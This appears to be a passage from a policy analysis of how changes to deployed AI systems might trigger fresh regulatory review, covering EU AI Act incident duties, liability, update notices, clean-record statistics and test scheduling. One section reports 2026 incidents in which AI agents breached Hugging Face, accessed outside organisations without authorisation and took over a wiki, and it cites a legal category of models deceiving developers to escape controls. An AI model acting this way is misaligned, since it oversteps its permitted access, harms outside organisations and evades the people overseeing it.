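**Access limits set by the host.** Cloud companies often host models for other developers. CERRE notes that the Act hardly considers these intermediaries, although they could be key to monitoring risk and sharing information. A host can check who its customers are, cap their token use and suspend accounts, so it can stop some dangerous uses before they do harm. But it may not know what a customer's tools are connected to, and closer monitoring would expose confidential data. It also has no control over model weights that customers run on their own machines. Access limits are best suited to severe misuse, such as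 cyberattacks, where the pattern of requests may itself be suspicious.

**Notice of material changes.** A duty to report every change would produce too many notices to read. A developer with 100,000 customers who each made one change a month would receive 1.2 million notices a year. It would be more useful to require a firm that becomes the provider of a high-risk system to tell the original provider, and to require a supplier to tell its customers when an update changes outputs that other systems use.

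In the hospital, the second notice might be a single sentence, such as "The share of patients over 75 rated high-risk has fallen from 40% to 30%." These duties would probably achieve more for their cost than the other remedies, most of which work only if someone knows a change has happened. The July amendments to Article 25 did not include a duty to notify the original provider.

Liability gives firms a reason to be careful even if no regulator knows about a change, because they may have to pay compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect.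 A supplemental type certificate divides responsibility in much the same way.

A patient harmed by a late alarm could claim under these rules, but would have to connect the injury to another company's rating update. This would be easier because courts can order firms to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of a job. An employee whose work the office assistant gave to someone else would have to rely on employment, discrimination or data protection law.

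## Monitoring and incident reports as triggers for fresh review

A change plan or a duty to give notice works only if someone recognises that a change has happened. A regulator can instead monitor a product's effects and review it again when it harms someone or performs worse than before. This could catch a new connection added by a hospital or a larger token budget set by a customer, even if nobody reported the change. However, the review can start only after the effect has occurred and someone has noticed it.

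### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the legal requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72*. The ward monitor's vendor would therefore have good reason to study how its alarms depend on another vendor's risk ratings. It would need the hospital's data to do so, but Article 72 does not specify how much the hospital must supply.

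Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

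The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. For medical devices, providers report only breaches of fundamental rights this way.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of indirect harm, such as a doctor missing an illness because a system wrongly rated the patient as low-risk. But it excludes harm that results from wrong or unexpected use. If a hospital connects its patient monitor to a scheduling agent and a ward ends up short of nurses as a result, the monitor's vendor could argue that nobody expected that use. Harm from many of the changes that other firms make could therefore fall outside the reporting rules.

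A report does not automatically lead to a new conformity assessment. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. A new assessment would follow if the correction were itself a substantial modification.

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the firm to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. *Article 82* covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. *Article 82* suits risks created by connections between products, because the authority doesn't have to show that any firm broke a rule.

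The duties in Articles 72 and 73 probably apply to few systems so far, because in July the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. They did not postpone the two articles themselves.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that signed the code of practice must also reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The same evidence can require an updated model report. Near misses matter because a company can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

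### Incident reports in California and New York

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

California requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four things: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

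New York gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its amended law follows California's in many other ways, so it probably covers similar incidents. Neither law appears to require new tests after a report, although a company's own safety framework may.

New York's shorter deadline helps only once the developer knows about the incident. If a security company's agent attacked a hospital, the model's developer might first learn of it from the news. Most of California's incident categories also require serious harm to have occurred, so a near miss that revealed a dangerous new combination of tools would usually go unreported.

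### What followed the incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models and had acted unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger duties to share information.

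OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that later incidents may not be. Other lawyers dispute that the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report.

By October 9, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's post reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter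 #115*, 2026). By December 6 it was assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month.

The incidents therefore did lead to review, though slowly. This is only modest evidence that incident reports trigger review. The review concerns the developers' own practices, so it doesn't show what would happen after a customer changed a system, and requesting information is a much weaker step than withdrawing a product. An open letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

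Another case shows how long an effect can go unreported. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that the event meets the legal definition, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The activity dated from the spring, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived. Monitoring public forums, which the code lists as one method a developer may use, might have revealed the problem sooner.

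### How much a clean record proves

If few incidents occur, a firm may want to use its clean record as evidence of safety. Suppose that each use of a system causes harm with probability *p*, independently of every other use. The chance of *n* uses without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The firm therefore needs about 30,000 uses without a harmful event to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. At 3,000 uses a month, that takes ten months. If one harmful event occurs during that time, the firm needs about 47,000 uses in total to rule out the same rate.

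The table shows what the firm would see in a single month.

| True rate of harm | Expected harmful events in 3,000 uses | Chance of a clean month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

Monitoring works well for the first two rows if people can see the errors. An assistant that gives one customer in a hundred the wrong return deadline will draw complaints within days. For the last row, the firm would wait almost three years on average for the first event.

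A wrapper change restarts the count. If the firm adds a payment tool after seven months, its 21,000 clean uses exclude a rate above 1 in 7,000 only for the system without the tool. The firm then needs another ten months to reach its goal, or 17 in all. A firm that changes its wrapper every month never collects more than 3,000 uses of one configuration, so it can never exclude a rate below 1 in 1,000 this way.

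A firm could reasonably object that correcting a spelling in a prompt shouldn't erase seven months of evidence. It can carry over some of the record if it has good reason to think the change doesn't affect the harm in question. But then the conclusion rests partly on that judgement, which the monitoring was supposed to check. Ten firms with 3,000 uses each could pool 30,000 in a month, but pooling has the same difficulty because each firm has probably built a different wrapper.

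Undetected harm weakens the evidence further. If monitoring detects only a fraction *d* of harmful events, the upper bound becomes 3/(*nd*). For example, if staff notice only one in ten wrongly rejected job applicants, 30,000 uses with no detected harm rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. In the hospital example, six fewer early warnings a year would look like six ordinary patients whose condition got worse, so nobody would file an incident report.

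Uses are often not independent of one another either. A refund assistant could handle 30,000 requests correctly until a swindler finds wording that tricks it, and then lose money on the next thousand.

The people in the sample also bear the risk while the firm collects the data. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 uses will harm about three people on average. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale would expose patients to this kind of risk.

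### What users learn about an update

Users are often the first to notice that a system behaves differently, but they may not know why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where people can't understand why the same input now produces a different output. The explanation may not exist, may be in a file the user can't access, or may be too technical to help.

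One example is software that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After a firmware upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update stays within the limits of the original assessment, so the provider doesn't need a new assessment. But the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes. Doctors still judge when to trust it from their experience with the earlier version.

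Telling users about every update would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider measure several properties of the system at deployment, *m*(*t*₀), and after each update, *m*(*tᵢ*). It would tell users about the update if the distance between the two exceeded a threshold:

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

The threshold for notifying users is stricter than the limit for a new assessment, so users would hear about changes that the law permits but that still affect how they should work. Doctors would see a short banner in the software naming the affected patients, and could tap it once to see a comparison. Managers would get a summary, and auditors would get a full log. The provider would also record that the hospital had received the notice. Without that record, the provider and the hospital could each show that it had followed the rules, even if a doctor who didn't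 know about the update sent a patient to the wrong place.

The proposal depends heavily on what the provider measures. If the provider tracked only overall accuracy, the stroke update would probably not trigger a notice, because accuracy barely changed.

A fixed baseline can also hide large changes between updates. Suppose the software recommends transfer for 30% of patients over 75 at deployment, and ε is five percentage points. An update that raises this to 38% triggers a notice, and doctors adjust. If the next update lowers it to 31%, the system is only one point from the baseline, so nobody hears about the seven-point fall. The provider could avoid this by also comparing each update with the last version that users knew about.

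Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested their scheme with users, and they leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to later work. The scheme also assumes that the provider knows about the update. When a hospital changes its own connections, the hospital has to tell its doctors.

### Version logs, repeated tests and fixed dates

A version log records which configuration was in use at each moment. It requires little beyond storage and consistent record-keeping. An investigator can use it to compare the configurations before and after an incident. The log needs entries from both the provider and the deployer, since neither controls the whole configuration.

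Repeated benchmark tests can reveal a fault without an incident report, as Anthropic's broader tests did with Claude Code. The main drawback is having to write new tests for each tool that someone connects.

Returning to an earlier version is the quickest remedy, but users have to adjust again, and an old model has the same drawbacks as a pinned one. After a serious incident in the EU, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in any way that could obscure the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and altered logs among the changes to consider. A provider that has saved a full copy of the faulty system can give it to the investigators and restore the old version for users.

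Re-assessment on fixed dates can also catch small changes that have accumulated unnoticed. The choice of interval is a trade-off. Let a test cost *C*, let new faults arise λ times a month, and let each fault cost *H* a month until a test finds it. With a test every *T* months, a fault lasts *T*/2 months on average, so the total monthly cost is:

*C*/*T* + λ*HT*/2

The total monthly cost of testing and faults is lowest when the time between tests, in months, is *T* = √(2*C*/(λ*H*)), where *C* is the cost of each round of tests, λ is the average number of faults per month and *H* is the monthly cost of a fault. The bank's compact set of tests for its loan agent cost $2,400. If a fault arises every ten months on average and costs $12,000 a month, the bank should test every two months, at a total cost of about $2,400 a month. Testing every six months would raise the total to about $4,000 a month,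 because faults would last longer.

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault, so it understates the losses from relying on poor tests. A fixed test date also gives firms a reason to postpone risky changes until just after the test. An authority could reduce this incentive by choosing some test dates at random.

Someone also has to test the system as the deployer has configured it. Uuk reports that, from December 2, 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before use and update that assessment if relevant elements change. A fixed review date would add protection where the deployer overlooks a change. Neither the deployer nor the provider of an office assistant outside the high-risk category has this assessment duty, however many tools the deployer has connected.
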